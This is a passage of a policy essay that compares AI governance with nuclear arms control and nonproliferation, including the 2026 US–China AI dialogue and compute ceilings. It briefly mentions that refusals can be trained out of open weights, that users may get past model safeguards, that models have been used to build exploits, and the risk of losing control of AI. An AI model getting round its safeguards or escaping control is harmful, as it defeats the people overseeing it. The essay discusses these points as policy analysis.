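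Al Ramiah and colleagues cite a forecast that the leading laboratories could cross critical danger thresholds as early as 2027 or 2028. If that is roughly right, a first agreement could not wait for better chips and would have to rely on registers, visits to large data centres, electricity records and intelligence, much as SALT I relied on satellites. These methods could probably reveal a huge undeclared cluster, but not what a declared one was training.

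### Can anyone cap a general-purpose technology?

The most common objection to such limits is that AI is not a weapon. Unlike a cap on ballistic missiles, a cap on computing power might hurt hospitals or banks, since the same chips can train a model for drug design or for cyberattacks, and one model may be able to do both. Fujimoto and Benz add three difficulties from an article by Henry Kissinger and Graham Allison. Private companies lead the development of AI, whereas governments built the bomb. AI is digital and can advance in small laboratories, while nuclear weapons need large plants. AI also changes so quickly that the technology may be different by the time negotiators finish.

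The usual reply is that governments can count the inputs to AI even if they cannot separate its civilian and military uses. IAEA inspectors have tracked uranium for decades without a ban on nuclear power. Even the treaties limiting nuclear arsenals covered some dual-purpose equipment, such as heavy bombers, which can carry conventional or nuclear bombs. The reply works best against the claim that frontier AI can come from anywhere. A small laboratory can produce good ideas, but the largest training runs still need thousands of chips in one place or linked by fast connections.

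It does not answer the point about what a country gives up. Ordinary power reactors do not need weapons-grade uranium, so a country loses little by forgoing it. AI has no such gap between useful and dangerous levels of capability. The ability to find flaws in software helps both a bank's security team and a thief, and customers pay the most for the most capable models. Counting is possible, but a ceiling low enough to reduce the danger would also reduce the benefits, so governments will be slower to accept it than they were to limit missiles.

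Speed is a stronger objection to fixed numbers than to agreements in general. A treaty could include a procedure for changing its ceiling, though only between governments that trusted it to work. Fujimoto and Benz suspect that it is too early for AI arms control and suggest starting with *confidence-building measures*, such as notifications and information exchanges, which reduce risk through openness without setting limits.

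### Washington and Moscow in 1972, Washington and Beijing now

SALT I was possible because neither superpower was far ahead. In AI, the American government believes it is ahead and wants to stay ahead. In November 2026, US treasury secretary Scott Bessent said that American laboratories needed to keep their lead because it was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models, and that Chinese chipmakers were "probably many years behind", according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

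Countries have trouble agreeing on a numerical limit when one is ahead of the other. Suppose the largest American training runs used 5 × 10²⁶ operations and the largest Chinese ones used 10²⁶. A common ceiling of 2 × 10²⁶ would force American companies to cut their largest runs by 60 per cent while letting Chinese companies double theirs. A freeze would instead leave China permanently behind, as a freeze on warheads would.

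Parity was easier to accept in 1972 because both sides would have remained vulnerable even if one had built another hundred missiles. Nobody knows whether a lead in AI would also leave both sides vulnerable. A government will not sign away a lead that it expects to bring lasting dominance, and it will see no need for a treaty if it expects AI to be an ordinary technology. Limits appeal mainly to governments that think an advanced system could harm its owner as well as the rival, through an accident or a loss of control. Bessent has spoken of "shared risks", but he has not proposed a limit.

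Private ownership further complicates limits on AI, because in 1972 the two governments owned everything they agreed to limit. The US government would need laws to impose a ceiling on its AI developers, and so far it has relied on voluntary promises. In early October 2026 President Trump announced an accord that the leaders of six large American technology companies had signed to address concerns about AI (The Star's *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (2026)). Inspectors can still check private facilities, as the IAEA does at commercial nuclear power stations, but an AI developer has more secrets to lose than a power company because its most valuable property is a file of model weights.

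The last difference is that the size of the harm from AI is disputed. American and Soviet officials disagreed about strategy, but both had measured what a warhead does. Estimates of the danger from AI vary so much that two reasonable officials could disagree about whether any limit is worth having. If a ceiling costs a country $200 billion a year and a catastrophe would cost $100 trillion, the ceiling is worthwhile only if it lowers the yearly chance of catastrophe by more than 0.2 percentage points. An official who thinks it would lower that chance by 1 point should accept the ceiling, and one who thinks it would lower it by 0.01 points should refuse.

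### The US–China dialogue of 2026

Trump and Xi Jinping met three times between May and November 2026 and discussed AI each time. The May talks in Beijing ended with nothing signed (Stan 2026, *The last Trump-Xi AI talks produced nothing. Round two*).

In September the US and Chinese governments held what China's commerce ministry called their first dialogue on AI, as part of trade negotiations in the United States (Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026)). Expectations for the summit that followed were low. On 24 September, the day Xi came to the White House, Trump said AI would be a big topic but that he wanted to "leave it exactly where it is", according to Political Wire's *Trump Says No Moves Toward U.S.-China AI Guardrails* (2026). Xi called for AI safeguards during the visit.

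The governments nevertheless agreed at the summit to set up a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, and a channel for alerting each other to AI incidents. The White House calls the dialogue the "Super Intelligence Dialogue", after Trump's preferred term for AI, and told reporters that both sides had agreed to use that term. The Chinese text, quoted beside the American one in ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), still uses "AI Dialogue".

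The channel resembles the hotline that Washington and Moscow set up in 1963, nine years before SALT I. It is the kind of confidence-building measure Fujimoto and Benz recommend, but the governments have published few details. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, noted that it was unclear which incidents would be serious enough to report. In mid-November there was still no public information about who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear*.

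Both governments had scheduled the next round of the dialogue for November. On 10 November Bessent said he expected it to cover how each country tests advanced models before release and how to keep "human judgment firmly in command". He also said the coming summit in Shenzhen would advance the dialogue, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). On 17 November the round was still due. It is unclear whether it took place as a separate meeting or the leaders' conversation replaced it.

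That conversation was on 19 November. Trump told NBC afterwards that he and Xi thought it would be good to have "at least minimum guardrails", but that they had not discussed what "minimum" meant. He also said he opposed strong regulation of AI and would not allow it (BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026)). Three days before the meeting, his administration had further restricted China's access to advanced AI chips.

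The most specific result concerned weapons. Bessent said the next day that the two leaders had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, and that AI should not act autonomously in "major military actions". This goes further than the 2024 understanding between Joe Biden and Xi, which covered only the decision to use nuclear weapons. But Udinmwen (2026) pointed out in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither government has explained how the new agreement would work.

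The military understanding governs how the two countries use AI and does not limit how capable their models may become. Compliance would be very hard to check from outside, because a strike an officer approved after careful thought looks the same as one approved in two seconds on a machine's advice. The understanding might still be useful if both armed forces write it into their own procedures. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December, at the G20 summit in Miami.

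## What controls on the spread of AI would have to hold back

A limit on the leading AI developers would make it easier for everyone else to catch up. Controls on the spread of AI would have to slow them down, as the NPT and supplier controls have slowed newcomers to nuclear weapons. The nuclear rules can focus on highly enriched uranium and plutonium, but AI has no single ingredient that every newcomer needs. A newcomer can get an existing capability in at least five ways.

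### Five routes to an existing capability

| Route | What the newcomer gets | What it still needs | Who could stop it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips, bought or rented | The means to train a model | Engineers, data and money | Chipmakers, cloud companies and their governments |
| Published methods | Know-how | Chips, data and engineers | Almost nobody, after publication |
| Distillation | A stronger model's answers to train on | Chips and a model of its own | The stronger model's developer, by screening customers |
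| Stolen weights | The model itself | Chips to run it | The developer's security staff |
| Open-weight release | The model itself, legally | Chips to run it | The developer or its government, but only before release |

A newcomer needs chips to train a model but can rent them instead of buying them. The US House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party found that Chinese companies legally buy large numbers of advanced AI chips and get round export controls by using chips they are barred from buying through the cloud. Customs officers cannot stop this at a port because a rented chip stays in its data centre. To control rentals, governments would have to make cloud companies check who their customers are.

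In *distillation*, a developer trains its own model on a stronger model's answers to a large number of questions. The developer can copy some of the stronger model's abilities this way without seeing its weights. Michael Kratsios, President Trump's science adviser, has accused the Chinese company Moonshot AI of distilling models made by Anthropic, a leading American developer, according to the technology site The Decoder. Anthropic and its competitors can look for suspicious accounts, but a careful distiller's account resembles that of any other heavy user.

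Someone who steals a model's weights can use the model without training it. At two bytes per parameter, a model with 500 billion parameters is a one-terabyte file, which would fit on a portable drive and could be sent abroad over an ordinary one-gigabit connection in a little over two hours. *AI and the A-bomb* (Klyman and Piliero, 2024) contrasts this with a nuclear programme, where reactors, fuel, centrifuges and scientists have to cross borders and are relatively easy to notice.

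When a developer releases a model's weights openly, anyone can get them without theft. Open release also removes most of the developer's safeguards, because a company can watch for misuse and ban users only while the model runs on its own servers. Some models are trained to refuse harmful requests, but anyone with the weights can usually train the refusals away.

A single AI developer can undermine controls far more than a single nuclear exporter could. Pakistan had to supply enrichment technology to one buyer at a time, whereas a company that publishes its model weights supplies everyone at once. If ten developers reach a dangerous capability and each has an independent 80 per cent chance of keeping its weights private, the chance that all ten do so is about 11 per cent (0.8¹⁰).

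### How far behind the open models are

If nobody stops open-weight releases, a new capability spreads widely in roughly the time it takes open models to catch up with closed ones. The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) measured this lag for hacking skills in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*. The American government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) and the research group Epoch AI have also published estimates. All the open-weight models named in the table are Chinese.

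| Source | Open-weight model | Ability | Lag behind closed models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | The best since January | General | 4 months on average |
| CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro | General | About 8 months |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2 | General | About 6 months |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2 | Hacking | About 4 months |
| AISI | GLM-5.2 | Hacking | 4 months on short tasks, almost 7 on simulated networks |
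| Epoch AI, October 2026 | GLM-5.3 | Hacking | 6 to 7 months |

These estimates agree fairly well, even though each group used its own tests. AISI gave the models 70 short tasks, such as finding a flaw in a program, and then had them attack simulated company networks. The network it describes in most detail has about 20 machines, and an expert would need about 20 hours to complete the attack. The simulated networks had no active defenders, so the results are a better guide to how the models compare than to what they could do to a well-protected company.

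It is less clear whether the lag is shrinking. AISI measured a lag of 6 to 10 months for open models released between January and September 2025, and 4 to 7 months in 2026. But Epoch AI's estimates of the general lag rose slightly, from about three months in October 2025 to four in May 2026. Zvi Mowshowitz writes in *On Kimi K3* that "the months are denser now", meaning that a month of lag is a larger gap in capability when the leaders are improving faster.

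Moonshot's Kimi K3, released in July 2026, shows how much the lag can vary between skills. It beat the best American models in a ranking of front-end coding (building the visible part of websites), according to Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026). It was well behind them at writing software exploits, though CAISI based that preliminary result on a single benchmark of 41 tasks. Distillation would help explain the difference, because a model trained on another's answers can learn only what those answers contain, and the American companies try to stop their models from helping with exploits.

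### A capability gets cheaper, but a bomb's material does not

Suppose governments did manage to stop every theft and every open-weight release. Newcomers would then have to train their own models, and the cost of doing so would keep falling. If a capability costs $1 billion to create today and the cost falls threefold each year, then:

*cost after t years = $1 billion ÷ 3^t*

The cost would be $333 million after one year, $111 million after two and about $12 million after four. It would fall below $1 million in a little over six years. A few dozen governments and companies might spend $1 billion on a model, but thousands of organisations could afford $12 million, including universities and some criminal groups.

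Nothing similar has happened with nuclear weapons. Better centrifuges have made enrichment cheaper, but the amount of uranium a bomb needs has barely changed. Skilled designers can reduce it somewhat, but not by a factor of 81.

A threefold yearly fall in the compute needed for a given level of performance is a reasonable assumption and may be too low. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), by Anson Ho and colleagues, estimated that this compute had halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023, which is nearly a threefold fall each year, not counting cheaper chips. Epoch AI's database includes some larger falls. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, took an estimated 3.3 × 10²⁵ operations to train. Ten months later, the Chinese company Z.ai released GLM-4.7, which scored slightly higher on Epoch's index after about 4.4 × 10²⁴ operations, less than a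 seventh as many. One pair of models cannot establish a trend, and GLM-4.7 may owe part of its score to methods or answers taken from stronger models, though a newcomer would have the same advantages.

GLM-4.7 is also below the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ operations, as are DeepSeek-V3.2 and Kimi K2.5 by the same estimates. A compute threshold that covers the leaders' models can therefore miss models that were trained with less compute but match what the leaders could do a year earlier.

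A capability also gets cheaper to use. On hacking tasks that both models solved every time, AISI found that Anthropic's Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 a task and DeepSeek V4 Pro, released five months later, cost $0.28. The gap was much smaller for another pair released four months apart, at $15.17 and $6.12. These are advertised prices, so they partly reflect what each company chooses to charge. Epoch AI found in 2025 that models small enough for consumer hardware matched the performance of frontier models within a year.

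### What Washington has tried

The closest American counterpart to the NPT's division of the world was the Biden administration's Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion, issued in January 2025. This "Diffusion Rule" put countries into three tiers. The United States and 18 close allies could get advanced chips with few restrictions, while China, Russia and other countries under American arms embargoes could get almost none. Most countries, including India and Israel, were in the middle tier. Each of these had a quota of roughly 50,000 chips over three years and could get more by meeting security conditions.

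The rule also required a licence to export the weights of the most advanced closed models, but it did not cover published weights, as Cheung and Wang (2026) point out in *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models*. The Trump administration withdrew the rule in May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, and has not replaced it. Unlike the NPT, the rule was one government's decision, and the countries in the lower tiers had not agreed to it.

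The older controls on chips have lasted longer. Since October 2022 the United States has required licences to sell China the most advanced AI chips, but it has repeatedly changed which ones it allows. In December 2025 Trump said Nvidia could sell China the H200, a powerful chip from its previous generation, in return for a quarter of the revenue. His administration tightened the rules again in November 2026.

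The Trump administration started with a voluntary system for models. Trump's executive order of 2 June 2026 (the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*) directs officials to build a classified test of models' hacking ability. The director of the National Security Agency then decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". Developers may give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before other trusted partners get it. Under the order's terms, nothing in this part authorises mandatory licensing. An official has since said that the framework is final (CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*). So far it reportedly does not cover open models (The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*), although open release is the form of spread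 that is hardest to reverse.

Ten days after signing the order, the government imposed a much stricter control. On 12 June, according to AsiaOne's *Anthropic disables top-tier AI models after US order limiting foreign access* (2026), the government used export-control powers to order Anthropic to block all foreign nationals from using its two most capable models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Officials feared that hostile users would get past the models' safeguards. The ban covered foreigners inside the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees, so the company shut the models down for everyone.

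The government soon let more than 100 American companies and federal agencies use Mythos again, and on 30 June Anthropic announced that the government had relaxed the controls. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, reports that the company promised to let federal testers examine its future models before release. The episode showed that the US government can quickly shut off a closed American model, but that doing so can also cut off permitted users when the developer cannot easily separate them from forbidden ones.

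### Why Beijing favoured open weights, and why it is having second thoughts

None of these measures would have stopped Moonshot from publishing Kimi K3's weights on 27 July 2026 for anyone to download. According to Cheung and Wang, Chinese legal scholars have noticed that American law does not restrict published weights, so Chinese models can spread where Chinese chips or cloud services might not. By July some people in Washington wanted to ban open-weight models from certain countries. A ban could reduce their use in the United States but would not affect copies elsewhere.

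China has several reasons to support open release. It has much less computing power than the United States, and outside developers partly make up for that by improving its models. Published weights also let Chinese chipmakers tune their hardware to popular models, which makes the industry less dependent on Nvidia. Free models are also a form of foreign aid. Twenty-nine countries became founding members of a World AI Cooperation Organization in Shanghai in July, and Alibaba's Qwen models already have more than 100,000 derivatives on Hugging Face, the main website for sharing models. Chinese companies have commercial motives too. Li Zixuan, a product director at Z.ai, said that American customers would not trust a Chinese company's hosted service, so the company had to release its models openly to enter that market.

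Beijing's doubts are about hacking. FDD's *Beijing Grapples With Controlling Its Domestic AI Sector* (2026) reports that China began considering export controls on models a month after Washington imposed its own on Anthropic. According to CNAS's *Can China Keep Its AI Open?* (2026), the commerce ministry met Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai to discuss the most advanced models, with options as strict as barring their public release. Officials at those meetings also suggested treating the theft or leaking of AI technology as a national security offence.

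In May the law professor Chen Bing proposed a three-tier system for releasing AI technology at a meeting convened by China's highest court. Developers of basic open-source technology would only have to file paperwork. Frontier technology would need a security assessment and face export controls, and developers would in principle not release the most sensitive technology. Another scholar, Huang Li, would forbid the release of any model that could help someone make biological or chemical weapons or find weaknesses in computer systems. The ban on models that could help find such weaknesses would cover many ordinary coding models. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) similarly proposes that developers everywhere base how openly they release each model on a risk assessment.

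On 16 October China's commerce ministry published draft export controls on 23 AI technologies. The draft would ban exports of technology for generating malicious code and restrict exports of technology for finding software flaws, according to EconoTimes' *China Proposes AI Cyber Export Controls as GLM-5.3 Weights Go Public* (2026). It would also ban exports of the core technology of models trained on sensitive national data (Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026)).

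The draft's exemptions matter as much as its bans. According to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026), foreigners could still use Chinese models through websites, apps and application programming interfaces (APIs), which let a customer's software send requests to a model on the developer's servers. Technology that is already public would be exempt, and open-source exports would get simplified licences. China could therefore withhold a future model's weights, but foreign companies could still distil it through an API. The draft also would not affect GLM-5.3, Z.ai's latest open-weight model, which people could already download while the ministry was collecting comments.

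Any tiered system depends on someone correctly measuring a model's dangerous abilities before release. CNAS, a Washington think tank, warns that if officials set the threshold badly, a dangerous model could pass and spread worldwide. That mistake would be harder to contain than wrongly approving a centrifuge sale, because the exporter can still refuse to send spare parts.

### The case against a nonproliferation model

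Critics of the nuclear comparison mostly accept that AI can be dangerous, but object that nonproliferation depends on features of nuclear technology that AI lacks.

For Klyman and Piliero, the most important of these is a clear line between peaceful and military use. The United States has relied on that line in nuclear energy agreements with nearly 50 countries. A model that helps chemists find new drugs could also help a terrorist make a nerve agent, and it has no separate dangerous mode that an inspector could look for.

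The line between civilian and military nuclear technology is blurry, and governments have argued for decades over who may enrich uranium and reprocess spent fuel. But those arguments are about a few kinds of plant. An AI regulator would face the same ambiguity in almost every product, and sometimes in a single request. For example, someone who asks a model to find the flaws in a program may want to fix them or exploit them.

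AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (2025), like Gheorghe, describes the nuclear regime as an export cartel, which can work only if its members control something that others can't get without them. The paper argues that AI has nothing of the kind. Computing power comes closest, but smugglers have brought large numbers of restricted chips into China, Chinese companies may in time learn to make their own, and better algorithms reduce the number of chips a developer needs.

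The same essay argues that nuclear weapons are valuable as soon as a state has one, while the value of AI rises gradually with performance. This is a good reason to expect that no single AI threshold will change a country's position in the world, but a weaker reason to dismiss danger thresholds, because a particular harm can still have one. For example, a model either can or cannot guide an amateur through the steps of making a pathogen, even if its general abilities improved smoothly.

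Demand may be the hardest problem. Few governments ever wanted nuclear weapons enough to pursue them, but almost every government and large company wants AI. In August an industry letter published by Microsoft (2026) called for the United States to build an open ecosystem, based partly on open-weight models, that spreads AI into every sector. Many users also want open models for defence. Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help protect itself during a security breach, and its chief executive, Clem Delangue, says systems that stop one attack can stop millions more.

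The critics propose different alternatives. Klyman and Piliero want governments to agree on conduct, and cite the 1972 US–Soviet agreement on incidents at sea, which regulated how close warships could come to each other without limiting the ships themselves. AI Frontiers recommends standards bodies like those for aviation and telecommunications. Helen Toner, a policy researcher and former OpenAI board member, argued in a 2025 essay that preventing a capability from spreading would require increasingly intrusive controls as the capability became cheaper. She would use the time before it spreads, which she calls an "adaptation buffer", to prepare for its misuse.

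### What delay is worth

Defenders of diffusion controls can accept most of this and reply that a delay is still useful. AI Frontiers concedes that export controls give a country "a window of time before competitors catch up". The cost calculation gives a rough idea of how long. If the cost of a capability falls threefold a year and controls multiply a newcomer's cost by *k*, then:

*delay in years = ln k ÷ ln 3*

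Controls that double the cost delay the spread of AI by about seven and a half months, and a fivefold increase delays it by about a year and a half. Each further doubling adds only about another seven and a half months, so long delays require extremely tight controls.

Chips are the obvious place to apply controls on the spread of AI. One Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes most of the most advanced chips, using machines from a single Dutch supplier, ASML. Klyman and Piliero have doubts about the nuclear comparison, but they agree that governments can control computing power and so affect who trains the best models.

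China's position allows a rough check of the formula. Liang Wenfeng, DeepSeek's founder, told investors in May that China has 5 per cent of America's computing power and is two years behind as a result. If a twentyfold shortage of compute acts like a twentyfold increase in cost, the formula gives a lag of 2.7 years, so Liang's estimate is plausible. But the measured lag for Chinese open-weight models is four to eight months. Benchmarks may overstate those models' abilities, and Liang had reasons to stress the shortage to investors. Chinese developers probably also use published methods and distillation to recover much of the time they lose to chip controls.

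Access to chips also limits what people can do with a model they have downloaded. An engineer at Z.ai told Cheung and Wang that publishing the weights of China's largest models changes little, because most people lack the computing power to run them on a threatening scale. Kimi K3, for example, has 2.8 trillion parameters, which fill 2.8 terabytes at one byte each, so a single copy needs about 20 chips with 140 gigabytes of memory each. Chip controls could stop a hostile group from running thousands of copies to attack many targets at once, but the group could still rent 20 chips, which is a concern if a single copy can do serious harm.

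Tighter controls might also strengthen the Chinese AI programme they are meant to hold back. An article in Lawfare, an American site on law and national security, argues that a shortage of chips makes Chinese companies more dependent on their government and so more willing to follow its priorities. Nuclear suppliers faced a similar problem, because a state that could not buy a plant had more reason to build one, but very few states had the industry to do so.

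The value of a delay depends on what people do with it. AISI treats the lag in hacking skills as time for defenders with access to the best closed models to find and repair weaknesses before attackers get similar tools. A repair can also help attackers, because it reveals the flaw. Epoch AI reported in October that GLM-5.3 had turned Firefox security fixes into working attacks on six releases, at about $1,000 each. The fixes were public, but users had not yet received them.

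## Whether AI needs both kinds of rule

Controls on the spread of AI can gain time, but they don't limit what the leading developers build next. Existing models could still spread under limits that apply only to those developers. Proposals for AI fall into five groups, depending on whom they would restrain.

| Position | Rule for the leaders | Rule for everyone else | Enough only if |
|---|---|---|---|
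| Frontier limits alone | A ceiling or a slower pace | None | Existing capabilities are safe to spread, and followers cannot overtake the leaders |
| Diffusion controls alone | None | Restricted access to chips, weights and services | The leaders can safely handle whatever they build |
| Both | Limits, safety rules or mutual deterrence | Restricted access | The leaders restrain one another and agree about the rest |
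| One regime for all | A common ceiling | The same ceiling | Every capable state joins, or the members can stop those that stay out |
| Resilience | None | None | Defences improve faster than attacks, and developers keep control of their systems |

### Who holds which position

Few people openly argue for frontier limits alone. A voluntary moratorium among the leading developers would come closest. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) describe a version in which the major powers would stop once a model showed a hazardous skill such as hacking. They expect it to fail because armed forces want those skills and none of the powers could check that the others had stopped.

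American policy has mostly relied on diffusion controls alone, restricting chip exports without capping what American companies build. Commercial interests make this policy hard to sustain. The Carnegie Endowment describes the Biden administration's Diffusion Rule as an attempt to balance controlling the technology against promoting American products and gaining leverage in deals with individual countries. According to NIPP (2026), a US defence-policy institute, the Trump administration justified withdrawing the rule by arguing that it "would have stifled American innovation". AI Frontiers' *Exporting Advanced Chips Is Good for Nvidia, Not the US* (2025) calls the administration's later approval of H200 sales to China a bet that hardware would create loyalty to American software.

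Hendrycks and his co-authors propose combining deterrence among the leading states with nonproliferation towards everyone else. Under the deterrence part, which they call *Mutual Assured AI Malfunction* (MAIM), if a state came close to building AI that could dominate its rivals, or that it might lose control of, the rivals would sabotage the project. They would start with espionage and covert tampering, and could go on to open cyberattacks and even missile strikes on data centres. The expectation of sabotage should deter each state from trying to build such AI. Threats may not deter terrorists or small pariah states, so governments would instead track chips, guard model weights and make companies screen their users. They would also agree never to release the weights of a model with the skills of an expert virologist.

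MAIM works differently from mutual assured destruction, to which Hendrycks and colleagues compare it. Under mutual assured destruction, a state deters an attack by threatening to retaliate, whereas under MAIM it threatens to destroy a rival's project before it is finished, which is closer to what Israel did to reactors in Iraq and Syria. Hendrycks and colleagues hope the threat will persuade rivals to accept inspections, so that nobody attacks a harmless data centre by mistake. Iran's experience suggests that carrying out the threat could have the opposite effect, since inspectors lost track of its enriched uranium after the 2025 strikes.

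*Chips for Peace* (O'Keefe, 2024) relies on law instead of sabotage. The United States and its democratic allies would regulate their own frontier developers, share the benefits of AI with other members, and keep advanced chips and cloud computing from states outside the agreement. A member that broke the rules would risk being expelled and losing its chip supply. The leading countries would have to meet safety standards, but O'Keefe does not propose a ceiling on capability. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2025) also starts from domestic regulation, and adds international bodies modelled on the IAEA and the NPT.

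In *International governance of advancing artificial intelligence* (2024), Emery-Xu, Jordan and Trager analyse a similar arrangement that they call "NPT+". A few states could develop the most advanced AI, under agreements or norms about its use, and would give other states access to its benefits as compensation. They think great powers would accept this more readily than limits on themselves. In a list of arms control treaties going back to the mid-nineteenth century, they find no case in which major powers accepted verifiable limits on developing a powerful military technology that had no substitute. This test is demanding enough to exclude the ABM Treaty, on the grounds that missile defences of the time would not have changed the strategic balance.

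NPT+ would be sufficient only if the temptation to take risks declined as AI improved. This happened with nuclear weapons, because an extra warhead added little once a state had a secure second-strike capability. If each more capable model keeps offering a large advantage, limiting who has advanced AI will not stop those who have it from racing.

### What researchers take from nuclear history

Sophia Hatz's *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from the nuclear domain. They cover the early control of a new technology, security strategy, international institutions and domestic safety rules. Hatz's main finding is that many of these works do not depend on AI being much like nuclear technology, because they use the nuclear precedent for purposes other than copying a treaty.

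Some writers on AI borrow concepts from nuclear policy, as Hendrycks and colleagues do with deterrence. Others look to nuclear history for warnings. The failure of the Baruch Plan, for example, suggests that rivals will reject a scheme that appears to lock in one country's lead. Still others use that history to make ambitious ideas respectable. Great powers once seriously discussed international ownership of all dangerous nuclear activity, so an international monopoly on the most advanced AI can at least be discussed.

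Hatz selected works that explicitly draw on nuclear history to discuss AI, so the sample probably favours people who find the comparison useful. Even so, most of the works that consider an "IAEA for AI" stress how different the two technologies are. The review therefore gives little reason to think that AI needs two regimes simply because nuclear weapons have them. The nuclear case is more useful for raising the question of whether a rule for those leading in AI would also deal with everyone else.

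### A ceiling above the danger threshold or below it

Even one nuclear bomb is dangerous, so any limit on warheads that the superpowers would have accepted would still have left them with dangerous arsenals. A limit on AI could be set either above or below the point at which AI becomes dangerous.

Suppose that training a model that can guide an amateur through making a pathogen takes 10²⁶ operations. If an arms control agreement caps training at 10²⁷, the leaders can lawfully build such a model, and the agreement limits only how far beyond it they go. Followers will gain the same capability later, as training costs fall or model weights leak. Stopping them requires a second set of rules, on nonproliferation, as it did with nuclear weapons.

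If the ceiling is 10²⁵, the leaders stay below the threshold, but any other developer can cross it by training a larger model. The ceiling therefore has to bind everyone, which turns the agreement between the leaders into a universal ban. It resembles the NPT's ban on a first bomb, except that the leaders accept it too. The two regimes merge, much as they would under a nuclear treaty that set every arsenal at zero.

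But a fixed ceiling will not stay below the threshold for long. If the compute needed to train a given model falls threefold each year, as assumed earlier, the model that took 10²⁶ operations will take only 10²⁵ after about two years (ln 10 ÷ ln 3 = 2.1). The leaders could then cross the threshold without breaking the agreement, and governments would again need separate rules for everyone else.

The most detailed proposal for a low ceiling on training computation is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which campaigns against building AI far more capable than people. According to MIRI's *Summary* (2026), states would have to report any training run above 10²² operations and forbid any above 10²⁴. The 10²⁴ ceiling is less than a tenth of the computation used to train GPT-4,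 which was released in 2023.

A ceiling this low has to apply well beyond the leading companies. With the chips in the earlier training example, a run of 10²⁴ operations would take about 320 chips and 90 days. MIRI estimates that 16 comparable chips cost about $500,000, so the hardware would cost about $10 million. The agreement would therefore move every cluster of more than 16 such chips into a monitored facility. A cluster of exactly 16 would need about five years to reach the ceiling.

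An international technical body could lower the ceiling as methods improved, to keep it below the threshold. In an emergency it could do so at once, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless the governing council approved it. States would also ban research that makes training much more efficient. This would keep the ceiling effective for longer, but governments would have to police ideas, which is much harder than counting chips. MIRI's researchers thought the plan would be technically sufficient if governments adopted it immediately, but warned that further advances in AI would weaken it.

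MIRI's agreement takes features from both nuclear regimes. Its basic promise follows Article I of the NPT, and its rules for gathering chips into declared sites draw on START I. A similar proposal, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, from *If Anyone Builds It*, notes that governments put the nuclear equivalents into separate treaties. But a single treaty would still need two kinds of enforcement. The United States and China could hold each other to the ceiling because either could exceed it if the other did. To enforce nonproliferation against states that refused to join, MIRI's agreement would permit sanctions and, as a last resort, cyberattacks or military strikes on facilities used in attempts to build superintelligence.

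Which case applies depends on the danger. Models already exist whose hacking skills alarmed Washington enough for it to cut off foreign users, so a limit on the next model comes too late for that capability. As far as anyone knows, no one has yet built an AI system that its developers cannot control, so a ceiling could still be set below that threshold. The threshold for help with biological weapons is harder to place, partly because safeguards hide what a model could do without them. Governments may therefore need both diffusion controls for hacking and a universal ceiling for superintelligence.

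### How the delays add up

Suppose the leaders would cross some danger threshold after *D* years at today's pace. If limits change their speed to a fraction *v* of that pace, and followers copy them after a lag of *L* years, then:

*followers cross after D ÷ v + L years*

The table uses illustrative values. *D* is two years and *L* starts at six months. The frontier limits halve the leaders' speed. The diffusion controls lengthen the lag by a year, as a threefold increase in a newcomer's costs would under the previous section's formula.

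| Rules | Leaders cross after | Followers cross after |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2 years | 2.5 years |
| Diffusion controls alone | 2 years | 3.5 years |
| Frontier limits alone | 4 years | 4.5 years |
| Both | 4 years | 5.5 years |
| Leaders stop three-quarters of the way; followers stay free | Not while they comply | 2.5 to 3.5 years |
| Everyone stops three-quarters of the way | Not while they comply | Not while they comply |

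The frontier limits delay the followers by two years and the diffusion controls delay them by one, for a total of three. The combined delay could be longer if the limits also halve the speed at which training gets cheaper. Followers would then take twice as long to catch up with leaders, so their lag would grow from a year and a half to three years, and they would cross the threshold after seven years instead of five and a half.

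The fifth row shows what happens when only the leaders stop. They reach their ceiling after a year and a half, and the followers catch up six months later, still half a year of progress from the threshold at today's pace. If the followers can keep up that pace by themselves, they cross the threshold after two and a half years, which is when they would have crossed it without a limit. If they manage only a third of that pace with no one to copy, they cross a year later. In both cases, the first developer to cross the threshold is one that no agreement covers.

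Slowing the leaders has the same weakness if the followers can advance independently. If the leaders move at half speed and the followers at full speed, the followers catch up after one year and then take the lead. A close race could be dangerous even before anyone crosses the threshold. Hatz cites a model of technology races by Stafford and colleagues in which closely matched competitors are especially dangerous.

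### Leaders who supply their followers

The effect of frontier limits therefore depends on how much the followers need the leaders. In the nuclear case, the followers hardly needed the leaders at all, which is the main reason ceilings on arsenals could not substitute for nonproliferation rules.

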